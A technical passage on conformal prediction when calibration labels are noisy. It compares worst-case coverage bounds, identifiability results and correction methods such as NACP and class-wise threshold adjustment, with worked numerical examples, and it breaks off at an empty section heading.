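Einbinder and colleagues have narrowed their claims over time. In their 2022 preprint, they argued that standard conformal prediction covers the true label unless someone designs the noise adversarially, and that correction is needed only in "pathological" cases. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Dispersive Label Noise* (Feldman, Einbinder and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the work, limits the claim in its title to noise that spreads the labels out. In the 2024 journal version, they keep this restriction and add that each task needs its own analysis. They still conclude that most practical settings need no correction, and that the most damaging noise in their tests is unlikely without a malicious attacker. The rare-to-frequent noise is hard to reconcile with these conclusions, since they describe it as "not uncommon" in medicine in both the preprint and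 the journal version.

Their best evidence comes from real annotators. In the CIFAR-10H test, human errors raised coverage to 93%. In another test, nine people listed the objects in 117 photographs. They erred mostly by omission, missing 1.25 objects per image on average and wrongly adding 0.5. Calibration with these labels still kept the share of missed objects within the chosen limit. But the models in both tests were trained on clean labels, so they had not learned the annotators' errors.

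Random flips are even less of a concern, because they lower coverage only if the prediction sets do worse than random sets of the same sizes. For data that arrive one at a time, *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates that, with 100 classes and a 90% target, the sets would have to average more than 90 labels for this to happen. It also found that coverage rarely fell below the target, even with an untrained network. This result doesn't extend to one-sided or shared errors, which are the ones in dispute.

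The harm from label errors also depends on which label counts as true. The CIFAR-10H test treated the majority vote as the truth, whereas *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) treats it as the noisy label in a simulation with three overlapping classes. If an input has a 60% chance of belonging to class A and a 40% chance of belonging to class B, a large panel always votes for A, so the labels don't reflect the uncertainty. Sets calibrated on such votes covered the true labels significantly less often than the votes. Majority votes are therefore a good stand-in for the truth when the image clearly shows the right label, as with a clear photograph of a car, but risky when it doesn't, as with a scan consistent with two diseases.

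Shared errors have also become more likely now that annotators often work from a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to tag 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines. They scored GPT-4's tags against the majority choice of five workers using F1, which penalises both missed and false tags. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who saw no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions. The model's tags were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from a change in the human labels. The task was subjective, so the experiment can't show that the new labels were less accurate. But if the unaided judgements are the target, calibrating with the assisted labels would make the threshold too low.

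Errors are easier to identify in a task with objective answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures, modelled the errors on those of real language models, and told participants that the figures came from an AI. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. When a real model makes the suggestions, each missed error leaves its wrong answer as the label, which will have a low score if the same model is later calibrated on it. Participants also rejected some correct suggestions, and those mistakes push the threshold up. The net effect on coverage, which the study did not measure, depends on which kind of mistake is more common.

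Replacing the human annotator with a second AI model doesn't make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In one set of benchmark results, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and their wrong answers matched in 99.87% of those cases. If one of them labelled calibration data for the other, about 22% of the labels would match the other model's wrong answers, which would lower the threshold. This pair is an extreme case, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question also chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so using more models as labellers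 would not have removed the shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also reports confident errors shared between OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it compared them on only 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

AI annotators also make one-sided errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six social-science labelling tasks. Some models avoided harmful labels and others overused them. On the political stance task, all three shifted strong views towards neutral. Average accuracy can hide such a bias, so the paper recommends measuring each class's error rate on a sample with reliable labels.

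Annotation projects can prevent some of the errors that annotators and models share. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual text-labelling project, shows annotators the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. This keeps the model's answer from influencing their first judgement, but people and models can still independently make the same mistake on a hard case.

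## What can be guaranteed when the true label probabilities cannot be recovered?

Noisy labels can raise or lower coverage of the true label, depending on the true label probabilities. If error rates vary with the input, no amount of noisy data reveals these probabilities. A developer who knows a limit on the noise can still guarantee some coverage, and for one kind of noise, knowing which label is more likely is enough.

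### Three worlds with the same data

Suppose annotators label an input as class 1 with probability 0.8 and class 2 with probability 0.2. At least three different explanations are consistent with these probabilities.

| World | True probabilities | Labelling errors | Recorded probabilities | True coverage of {1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | (0.8, 0.2) | none | (0.8, 0.2) | 80% |
| Only class 1 occurs | (1, 0) | a fifth of class 1 recorded as class 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | 100% |
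| One-sided errors | (0.6, 0.4) | half of class 2 recorded as class 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 60% |

If every input were like this one and the target were 75%, calibration would return {1} in all three worlds. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the 0.8 more precise.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula for two classes. Let p be the true probability of class 1 at an input, a the rate at which annotators mislabel class 1 there, and b the same rate for class 2. The recorded probability of class 1 is then

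(1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p).

For each input, the data give only the recorded probability, but the formula has three unknowns (p, a and b). Menon and colleagues assume that a + b is below 1, so that the recorded labels carry some information about the true ones. Even then, a recorded probability of 0.8 is consistent with every p from 0 (with b = 0.8) to 1 (with a = 0.2).

If the error rates are the same at all inputs, only two need to be found. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) assumes such noise and recovers the clean threshold from noisy data when the noise level is known. When the rates are unknown, several combinations of error rates and true probabilities produce the same noisy data, as *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) points out. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning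 without Anchor Points* (2021) makes the same point about rates that vary with the input.

Sometimes the recorded labels aren't enough to determine which true label is more probable. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves this for class-dependent noise, even if the developer knows how common each true class is. The only exception is when there are two equally common classes. In that case, class 1 is the more probable true label wherever its recorded probability is above its average over all inputs. Several independent labels per input would help, but most datasets keep only one. A proof reproduced in *InstanT* (2023) shows that three labels per input can identify the error rates where two cannot.

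### A limit on the share of wrong labels

Suppose a developer knows that at most a share ε of the labels is wrong, but not where the errors are. Clean and noisy coverage can differ by at most the share of wrong labels, so

P(set misses the true label) ≤ α + ε.

This disagreement bound holds for any classifier, score and kind of noise. To guarantee 1 − α coverage of the true label, the developer calibrates at α − ε instead of α. With 1,000 calibration examples, a 90% target and ε = 0.04, the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 941st.

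Clean coverage reaches the lower limit if, for every mislabeled example, the prediction set contains the recorded label but not the true one. This happens in the world with one-sided errors, where annotators mislabel 20% of the examples and {1} contains the recorded label 80% of the time but the true label only 60% of the time. In the world where only class 1 occurs, annotators also mislabel 20% of the examples, but {1} always contains the true label. Both worlds have the same records and error rate, so a developer who knows only these cannot narrow the range of 60% to 100%.

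The correction stops being useful as ε approaches α. At ε = α, the sets would have to contain the recorded label every time, which can only be guaranteed from a finite sample by including every label in every set. The threshold becomes infinite slightly earlier, once α − ε is below 1/(n + 1). If ε is larger than α, even sets that always contain the recorded label could miss the true one too often. If 6% of the labels are wrong, as estimated for ImageNet, the correction for a 95% target returns every label for every image.

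Results with real annotators can be far from this worst case. In *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (2024), Reinert, Clarkson and colleagues ran ordinary calibration with a 90% coverage target on CIFAR-10N, a set of small images labelled by crowdworkers.

| Wrong labels | Lowest coverage the bound allows | Measured coverage of true labels | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90.0% | 1.5 |
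| 9% | 81% | 94.0% | 2.0 |
| 18% | 72% | 97.7% | 3.2 |
| 40% | 50% | 99.0% | 5.5 |

The sets were already too large, and a worst-case correction would have made them even larger. With 18% or 40% of the labels wrong, it would have put all ten classes in every set.

### When the uncorrupted examples are a fair sample

A much tighter limit applies when the errors strike at random. Suppose the noisy data are a mixture

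(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of correctly labelled examples and Q is any other distribution, however harmful. Statisticians call this Huber contamination. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove that the probability of missing the true label is then at most

α / (1 − ε).

For example, if ε = 0.2, about 800 of 1,000 noisy examples come from P and 200 from Q. At a 90% target, the sets miss about 100 of the recorded labels. In the worst case, all 100 misses are among the 800 examples from P, a miss rate of 12.5%. These 800 are a fair sample of clean data, so the sets miss the true label of new examples at the same rate. The developer can restore the 90% guarantee by calibrating at α(1 − ε), which is 0.08 here.

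With the same share of errors, the disagreement bound allows 30% misses because it doesn't assume that the correctly labelled examples are a fair sample. The sets could miss the true labels of all 200 mislabelled examples, as well as 100 labels among the other 800.

Coverage can fall as far as the mixture bound allows. In *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, Wang (2026) simulated a numerical outcome and drew 20% of the calibration data from a distribution that the model predicts very well, so almost all the contaminated examples had low scores. Coverage of clean examples was 87.1% at a 90% target, which matches the mixture bound of 87.5% within sampling error.

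Input-dependent noise breaks the mixture assumption, because the correctly labeled examples are no longer a representative sample. If annotators make most of their mistakes on blurry photographs, sharp photographs are overrepresented among the correctly labeled examples. The mixture requires that, at every input, the recorded probability of each label be at least 1 − ε times its true probability. In the world with one-sided errors, class 2 has a true probability of 0.4 and a recorded probability of 0.2, so ε must be at least 0.5, even though only 20% of the labels are wrong.

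A developer could still use the mixture bound by setting ε to the highest error rate for any class at any input. The table compares the two bounds for a 90% target.

| Labelling errors | Share wrong overall | Highest error rate | Disagreement bound on misses | Mixture bound on misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common everywhere | 20% | 20% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Mostly on blurry photographs | 5% | 50% | 15% | 20% |
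| Lynxes at night always recorded as cats | 1% | 100% | 11% | none |

In the last row, the noisy data contain no night photographs labeled "lynx", so they can't be a mixture that gives the clean distribution any positive weight. Barber and colleagues note that this can happen even when the clean and noisy distributions are almost identical. The highest error rate is also harder to know than the average, because it may occur on a few unusual inputs that nobody has checked.

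### Limits on the distance between clean and noisy data

The disagreement bound can be loose because some label errors don't affect coverage. Suppose a scan is consistent with two diseases, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the recorded label is an independent random draw with the same probabilities. The true and recorded labels differ 48% of the time, but they have the same distribution, so any prediction set is equally likely to contain either one.

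The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Let d be this distance between the clean pairs (X, Y) and the noisy pairs (X, Ỹ). For a fixed threshold q, the set containing the label is an event, so F(q) and F̃(q) differ by at most d. Clean coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − d. The distance is never larger than the share of wrong labels, and it is zero in the two-disease example.

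Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also covers calibration examples from different distributions. They ask how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes if the new example trades places with one of the calibration examples. For independent examples, the loss of coverage is at most

(2/(n + 1)) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the new example. The factor of 2 appears because each swap changes the data in two places. If all n calibration examples have the same distance d, the loss is at most 2nd/(n + 1). With d = 0.02, this guarantees about 86% coverage at a 90% target, while the direct argument gives 88%. The direct argument is tighter because it uses the fact that all the noisy examples come from one distribution.

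Einbinder and colleagues turn the general bound into a correction in their Corollary 3, but the sign is wrong. They replace α with

α + 2nε/(n + 1),

where ε is a limit on the total variation distance. A higher miscoverage level lowers the threshold and shrinks the sets, which makes undercoverage worse. With 1,000 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the printed formula gives a level of about 0.14, so the sets would aim for 86% coverage. Perfectly clean labels satisfy any limit on the distance, and even they would have only 86% coverage. The safe correction subtracts the term, which gives a level of about 0.06. The same sign error appears in the 2022 preprint, where the term lacks the factor of 2.

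The corollary also uses the distance between Y and Ỹ, without the inputs. As with the faulty upper bound in Proposition 2, opposite errors can cancel in the label frequencies, so this distance can be zero even when coverage falls. The limit has to apply to input-label pairs, as it does in Barber and colleagues' theorem. Einbinder and colleagues acknowledge that the distance is hard to estimate without clean labels.

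Calibration uses only the scores, so a still smaller distance is enough. Define the score gap as

g = the largest value of F̃(t) − F(t) over all t, or zero if this is never positive.

Wang's Proposition 1 implies that clean coverage is at least 1 − α − g. The score gap counts only the thresholds at which the noisy labels have higher coverage than the true ones. If the noisy scores stochastically dominate the clean scores, the gap is zero, however many labels are wrong. In one of Wang's simulations, 20% of the outcomes were wrong but almost none of the errors had unusually low scores, and coverage was 99.98%. The three distances always come in the same order:

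score gap ≤ total variation distance ≤ share of wrong labels.

The smallest distance gives the strongest guarantee, but a developer who doesn't know the clean scores cannot compute it.

Wang also shows that the score-gap bound is essentially the best possible of its kind. For given n, α and g, the sharpness theorem states the lowest average coverage that any pair of clean and noisy score distributions can produce:

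E[max(B − g, 0)].

Here B is the rate at which the sets contain the noisy label once the calibration set is fixed. It has the Beta distribution from the section on calibration-conditional coverage. Wang's theorem also covers removing suspicious examples, and this is the case where none are removed. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and g = 0.05, the lowest coverage is 85.0%, and it approaches 1 − α − g as n grows.

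In the worst case, the clean scores are the same as the noisy ones, except that the lowest 5% have moved above all the others. This happens when the annotators' wrong labels have the lowest scores and the true labels of those examples have the highest. No guarantee based only on n, α and g can rule this out. The theorem considers every possible pair of score distributions, so knowledge of the classifier or the noise might exclude it.

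A developer may instead know how much a label error can change a score. If the true label never scores more than c above the recorded one, adding c to the threshold restores the guarantee. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) uses this idea for labels that are probability distributions estimated from several annotators' votes. It rarely helps with ordinary class labels, because replacing "cat" with "lorry" can change the HPS score from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

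### When the right ranking is enough

All of these limits allow for the worst possible errors. Some kinds of noise can't produce the harmful worlds, even if their rates are unknown. With two classes, suppose annotators mislabel both classes at the same rate r(x), which may take a different value below one half at every input. Setting a = b = r(x) in the formula of Menon and colleagues and rearranging gives

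recorded probability − 1/2 = (1 − 2r(x)) × (true probability − 1/2).

Because the factor 1 − 2r(x) is between 0 and 1, the noise moves the probability closer to one half but never past it. The more probable true label is therefore also the more probable recorded label.

A developer can use this without knowing r(x) or the true probabilities. Such noise meets the conditions of Proposition 2 of Einbinder and colleagues, which apply to each input separately. So if the model ranks the more probable label first at every input, a single threshold with a score such as HPS or APS covers the clean label with probability at least 1 − α. Any excess coverage comes from the one-label sets, because the noise makes the label they contain less probable.

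| Photograph of an animal | True probability of "fox" | Error rate | Recorded probability of "fox" | Coverage of {fox}: true minus recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In daylight | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.932 | +0.018 |
| At dusk | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.740 | +0.160 |
| At night | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.530 | +0.270 |

Equal error rates also rule out one of the three worlds, the one with one-sided errors. If the recorded probability of class 1 is 0.8, the error rate can be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the true probability is between 0.8 and 1. The set {1} therefore contains the true label at least 80% of the time.

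The argument depends on a correct ranking. If the model ranked "cat" first for the night photograph, the set {cat} would contain the recorded label 47% of the time and the true label only 20% of the time. For a one-label set at input x, the formula for random flips gives a difference between true and recorded coverage of

2r(x) × [P(the set contains the true label) − 1/2].

A few wrong rankings don't invalidate the guarantee if larger gains elsewhere offset them. But ranking errors matter most where labels are noisiest, which is also where the model is likely to rank worst.

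In principle, noisy data are enough to learn the ranking, because the best classifier for the recorded labels is also the best for the true ones. Menon and colleagues show that a classifier's excess error on true labels is at most

1/(1 − 2r_max)

times its excess error on recorded labels, where excess error means the error above that of the best possible classifier and r_max is the highest error rate at any input. If r_max is 0.45, the factor is 10, so a classifier within one percentage point of the best on noisy labels could be ten points from the best on true ones. And even a small excess error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking at every input.

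The guarantee also requires the same threshold for every class, because with separate thresholds a set could contain the less probable label and leave out the more probable one. The argument therefore gives marginal coverage but not label-conditional coverage.

Equal error rates are a strong assumption too, since readers miss faint tumours and report nonexistent ones at different rates. Menon and colleagues study a broader kind of noise, in which the two classes can have different error rates and errors are most common where the true label is most uncertain. Under further conditions, this noise preserves the order of the inputs, so an input with a higher true probability of class 1 also has a higher probability of being recorded as class 1. But the noise can still move an input's probability across one half, which changes its more probable label.

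Even with equal error rates and a perfect ranking, coverage is only known to be high enough. Exact 90% coverage would require knowing how much the noise has lowered each probability. Proposition 5 of Menon and colleagues shows that the true probability is above a level t exactly when the recorded probability is above

t + r(x) × (1 − 2t).

The error rate cancels only when t = 1/2. If the recorded probability of "fox" is 0.74, the true probability is 0.90 if the error rate is 0.2 but 0.80 if it is 0.1. A developer who doesn't know the error rate can't tell whether {fox} alone has 90% coverage at this input.

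### More than two classes

With many classes, the result still holds when labels are flipped at random, even at an unknown rate that differs between inputs. But real annotators tend to confuse similar classes, which can change the order of the less probable labels even if the top label stays the same.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how well noisy labels identify the most probable true label. For each class j other than the most probable true one, they divide two leads:

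(highest recorded probability − recorded probability of j) / (highest true probability − true probability of j).

The smallest of these ratios is the relative signal strength at that input. If no labels tie for most probable, it is positive exactly when the clean and noisy data have the same most probable label. With two classes that have the same error rate r(x), it is 1 − 2r(x).

Positive signal strength is enough to choose one label but not to build a prediction set. Zhu and colleagues compare two kinds of noise at an input with three possible classes, here called dog, cat and fox.

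| | Dog | Cat | Fox | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | |
| Recorded, noise A | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Recorded, noise B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

"Cat" is the most probable label under both noise A and noise B, and noise A has the slightly higher signal strength. But a user who wants 90% coverage at this input needs two labels, and the top two recorded labels under noise A are cat and dog. That set contains the recorded label 95% of the time but the true label only 75% of the time. Noise B moves every probability towards 1/3 and keeps the true order of the labels. Its top two are cat and fox, a set that contains the recorded label 90% of the time and the true label 95% of the time. A developer who sees only the recorded labels can't tell which kind of noise produced them.

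More data don't help where the noise changes which label is most likely. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that, for two classes, the worst-case excess error of any learning method is at least proportional to the average noise rate unless there are clean examples or strong assumptions. Zhu and colleagues extend this to K classes. If the signal may be weak or absent on a share ε of the inputs, no method can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K, however large the noisy sample. With ten classes and a tenth of the inputs affected, this limit is nine percentage points. They also find that training on the noisy labels as if they were correct comes close to the limit, so a more complex training method could not guarantee a much better ranking from the same data.

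## How are the sets corrected when the noise process is known?

A developer who knows how the labels went wrong can use the noisy scores to estimate the clean coverage of any threshold, and choose the threshold that gives 90% clean coverage. If labels are flipped at random, the estimate requires only the noise level and the average size of the prediction sets. If the noise depends on the class, it requires a matrix of error rates and more data. Because the estimate comes from a finite sample, a guarantee requires a safety margin. With many classes or heavy noise, the margin can be so large that the sets contain every label.

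### The equation for random flips

Under random flips, clean coverage exceeds noisy coverage by ε × [F(q) − R(q)], where R(q) is the average set size at threshold q divided by K, the number of classes. Rearranging gives

F̃(q) = (1 − ε) × F(q) + ε × R(q).

The first term on the right comes from the labels that the recorder kept, and the second from those drawn at random. Ignoring the noise can therefore be costly. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the target is 90%. Even if the sets contain every label that the recorder kept, that accounts for only 80% of the records. The other ten points have to come from the 20% of labels drawn at random, so the sets must contain half of those. They can only do so if they hold half of all the classes on average, which for a problem with 1,000 classes means 500 labels per set. In general, uncorrected calibration gives

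R(q) ≥ 1 − α/ε,

however good the classifier is. The limit matters only when ε is larger than α.

Actual prediction sets come close to this minimum. Reinert and colleagues simulated data with five equally common classes, trained a logistic regression on 10,000 examples with randomly flipped labels, and calibrated it on 10,000 more. They repeated this 25 times with a 90% coverage target.

| ε | Smallest possible average set | Measured average set | Measured clean coverage |
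|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 2.88 | 98.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 3.45 | 99.1% |
| 0.4 | 3.75 | 3.81 | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 99.5% |

With clean labels, the same model needed only 1.79 labels per set.

To correct the threshold, solve the equation for clean coverage:

F(q) = [F̃(q) − ε × R(q)] / (1 − ε).

The developer can estimate the right-hand side. The noisy calibration set gives F̃(q), and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate R(q) because it doesn't involve the recorded labels. The developer then picks the lowest threshold whose estimated clean coverage reaches the target.

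Suppose there are 20 classes, ε = 0.2, and the sets at the right threshold contain three labels on average, so R(q) = 0.15. Clean coverage of 90% then corresponds to noisy coverage of

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

The right threshold is therefore the 75th percentile of the noisy scores. Standard calibration would use the 90th percentile, and its sets would contain at least ten labels on average.

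### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of classes

Coby Penso, Jacob Goldberger and Ethan Fetaya developed this correction, called Noise-Aware Conformal Prediction (NACP), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025). Penso and Goldberger's 2024 method corrected the scores instead of the coverage curve, estimating each example's clean score from the recorded label and the noise level. But the threshold is a percentile of the scores, such as the 90th, and estimates that are right on average can still get that percentile wrong. NACP avoids this problem by estimating clean coverage directly at each threshold.

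Its guarantee allows for sampling error in F̃ and R. With n calibration examples, both measured curves are within

√(ln(4/η) / (2n))

of the true ones at every threshold, except with a small probability η (eta) that the developer chooses. In the formula for F(q), the error in R is multiplied by ε and the total is divided by 1 − ε, so the two errors together can grow by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). As Reinert and colleagues report the result, clean coverage then differs from the target by at most

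√(ln(4/η) / (2nh²)), where h = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε),

for all but a share η of possible calibration sets. With ε = 0.2 and η = 0.05, the limit is 7.0 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 2.2 points for 10,000. A developer with 10,000 examples who wants at least 90% can therefore aim for 92.2%.

The margin doesn't depend on the number of classes, because R is a single curve that averages over all labels. This makes the method suitable for problems with many classes. However, the guarantee applies only to random flips. The method also adds a margin when the labels are clean (1.5 points with 10,000 labels), although standard calibration would then need none to reach the target on average.

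### Class-dependent noise

If annotators confuse some classes more than others, the wrong labels no longer fall into the prediction sets at the rate R(q). Sesia and colleagues therefore correct a separate threshold for each class. Their Algorithm 1 requires the matrix M of mixture proportions, where Mₗⱼ is the probability that an example with recorded label l truly belongs to class j.

Recall that Fₖₗ(t) describes the scores of label k on examples of true class l, and F̃ₖₗ(t) its scores on examples recorded as l. With class-dependent noise,

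F̃ₖₗ(t) = sum over all j of Mₗⱼ × Fₖⱼ(t).

If M has an inverse V, multiplying by V undoes the mixing. The coverage inflation factor Δₖ(t), which is the clean coverage of class k minus its noisy coverage, becomes

Δₖ(t) = (Vₖₖ − 1) × F̃ₖₖ(t) + sum over all l ≠ k of Vₖₗ × F̃ₖₗ(t).

Only V and the noisy score distributions remain on the right-hand side.

For example, suppose the classes are "cat" and "fox", and 10% of the photographs in each recorded class really belong to the other. Then

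M = [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9] and V = [1.125, −0.125; −0.125, 1.125].

At some threshold, the prediction sets contain "cat" for 90% of the photographs recorded as cats and 30% of those recorded as foxes. For the class "cat",

Δ = 0.125 × 0.90 − 0.125 × 0.30 = 0.075,

so the sets contain "cat" for 97.5% of real cats. The same calculation for real foxes gives 22.5%. Mixing the two in the proportions of the recorded cats returns the observed figure: 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.90.

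Algorithm 1 applies this calculation to every candidate threshold:

1. Train the classifier on separate data and compute the score of every label, not just the recorded one, for each calibration example.
2. Group the examples by recorded label and measure each F̃ₖₗ.
3. Combine these shares with V to estimate Δₖ at each of the nₖ scores of label k on the examples recorded as k.
4. Sort those scores and find the smallest rank i for which i/nₖ + (estimated Δₖ) is at least 1 − α + δ, where δ (delta) is a safety margin.
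5. Use the score with that rank as the threshold for label k. If no rank qualifies, include label k in every prediction set.

The left side of the inequality in step 4 is the estimated clean coverage of class k. The table continues the example with 1,000 photographs recorded as cats and a 90% target.

| Rank of the threshold | Recorded cats whose set contains "cat" | Recorded foxes whose set contains "cat" | Estimated coverage of real cats |
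|---|---|---|---|
| 820 | 82.0% | 18.0% | 90.0% |
| 857 | 85.7% | 22.5% | 93.6% |
| 900 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 97.5% |

Standard calibration would put the threshold near rank 900. The corrected rule would put it at rank 820 without a safety margin, but puts it at rank 857 with the margin that Sesia and colleagues prescribe.

Theorem 2 of the paper guarantees that coverage is then at least 1 − α in every true class. It assumes nothing about the classifier's accuracy, and it also holds when noise makes standard sets too small. If the sets contained "cat" for 94% of the recorded foxes instead of 30%, Δ would be slightly negative, and the rule would raise the threshold above the standard one. But the theorem requires that M is known exactly and that errors are random within each true class. Under further conditions on the scores and the noise, Theorem 3 shows that coverage approaches the target from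 above as the smallest class grows.

### What the safety margin costs

Standard calibration fixes the rank of the threshold in advance, so its average coverage is known exactly. Algorithm 1 chooses the rank after looking at the scores, and it may choose one where the sample happens to look better than the population. The margin allows for this and for errors in the estimate of Δₖ:

δ = c(nₖ) + (2/√m) × (sum over l ≠ k of |Vₖₗ|) × B.

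Here m is the number of calibration examples in the smallest recorded class, and c(nₖ) is the average, over samples of nₖ scores, of the largest amount by which a sample overstates coverage at any rank. It can be computed with a short simulation. B is the smaller of K√(π/2) and 1/√m + √((ln(2K) + ln m)/2).

With 1,000 examples in each class of the cat and fox problem, c is about 0.020. The other term in δ is (2/√1000) × 0.125 × 2.07, or about 0.016, so δ is about 0.036. To be sure of 90% coverage, the developer has to choose a threshold whose estimated coverage is 93.6%. About 15,000 examples per class would reduce this margin to one percentage point.

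As label noise increases, the correction quickly becomes less precise, because separating the mixed classes magnifies sampling errors. The next table again uses two classes with 1,000 examples each.

| Wrong labels in each recorded class | Size of the off-diagonal entries of V | δ | Estimated coverage required for a 90% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.020 | 92.0% |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.036 | 93.6% |
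| 20% | 0.333 | 0.063 | 96.3% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.118 | over 100% |
| 40% | 2 | 0.281 | over 100% |

In the last two rows, practically no threshold can qualify, so every set contains both labels, which is worse than ignoring the noise. When 50% of the labels are wrong, both recorded classes are the same mixture, so M has no inverse and no amount of data would help.

### The optimistic variant

The margin can also exceed the correction when the noise is weak. If Δₖ is 0.01 and δ is 0.036, Algorithm 1 sets a higher threshold than standard calibration, even though the standard sets are already slightly too large. Sesia and colleagues therefore propose an optimistic variant, Adaptive+, which uses the lower of the two thresholds, so its sets are never larger than the standard ones.

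Using the lower of two thresholds is risky, because each may be high enough on average while the lower of the two is not. The coverage guarantee for this variant in Proposition 2 therefore needs an extra assumption:

Δₖ(t) ≥ δ − (1 − α)/nₖ for every t.

In the example, the right side is about 0.035, so the noise must raise coverage of each class by at least 3.5 percentage points. Stochastic dominance requires only that the noise not lower coverage. The cat and fox problem meets the stricter requirement at the ranks in the table, where Δ is between 0.075 and 0.08.

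As printed, however, the assumption can't hold for any calibration set of useful size. At a threshold below every possible score, the sets contain neither the clean nor the noisy label, so Δₖ is zero, which is less than 0.035. Sesia and colleagues call the assumption "not unrealistic", which is reasonable if it applies only to thresholds that the procedure might choose, and the proof requires it only for those. A developer still can't rely on the guarantee when the noise is too weak to raise coverage by δ. In that case the variant mostly uses the standard threshold, which is safe if the noise doesn't lower coverage.

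In the four-class simulations by Sesia and colleagues, both versions kept coverage at or above 90% in every class. Unlike the standard prediction sets, the corrected ones became smaller with more calibration data. With enough of that data, Adaptive+ gave smaller sets than both Algorithm 1 and standard calibration, and Sesia and colleagues recommend it in practice.

### One threshold for all classes

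Label-conditional coverage requires an accurate threshold for every class. The formula for δ uses the size of the smallest class, so a single rare class raises the margin for all the others. A developer who needs only marginal coverage can avoid much of this problem, because clean coverage averaged over classes can be written as a single average over the calibration set.

In the cat and fox problem, suppose the two classes are equally common. Each calibration example adds 1.125 to the total if its set contains the recorded label and subtracts 0.125 if its set contains the other label, so a set with both labels counts as 1. If the sets contain the recorded label 90% of the time and the other label 30% of the time, the average is 1.125 × 0.90 − 0.125 × 0.30 = 0.975, as before. In general, the weights come from the inverse of the matrix of probabilities that annotators record class j as class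 l. For random flips, the average reduces to the formula in NACP.

Reinert and colleagues use the same relation in Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction (CRCP). They estimate g(q) = F(q) − F̃(q) from the noisy scores and the known error rates and class frequencies. The threshold is the calibration score with the smallest rank i for which

i/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α − (estimated g) + C.

The margin C is a limit on the average error of the estimate. For random flips among equally common classes,

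C = ε/(1 − ε) × [(1 − 1/K)ⁿ + √(πK/n)].

Without noise, C and g are zero, so CRCP gives the standard threshold. But C grows with the square root of the number of classes, because the proof bounds the error of each recorded class separately and adds these bounds.

Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage*, remove this dependence for class-dependent noise. Their margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the whole calibration set, and doesn't grow with the number of classes. This helps most with many labels or very rare classes. The drawback is that coverage in a rare class may be far below 90%. Bortolotti and colleagues report informative sets with coverage close to the target on synthetic data, CIFAR-10H and BigEarthNet (a collection of satellite images).

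Which method is practical therefore depends heavily on the number of classes. The table gives the margins, in percentage points, calculated from the formulas for 10,000 calibration examples, equally common classes and ε = 0.2.

| Classes | Sesia and colleagues | Reinert and colleagues | NACP (η = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 18 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 58 | 14 | 2.2 |

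At a 90% target, a margin above ten percentage points puts every label in every set. However, the methods offer different guarantees. Sesia and colleagues guarantee coverage in each class, which is much harder with ten examples per class than with 2,000. CRCP guarantees coverage averaged over calibration sets. NACP gives a limit that holds for 95% of calibration sets, and it would need a larger margin to hold for more of them.

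### How the corrections perform

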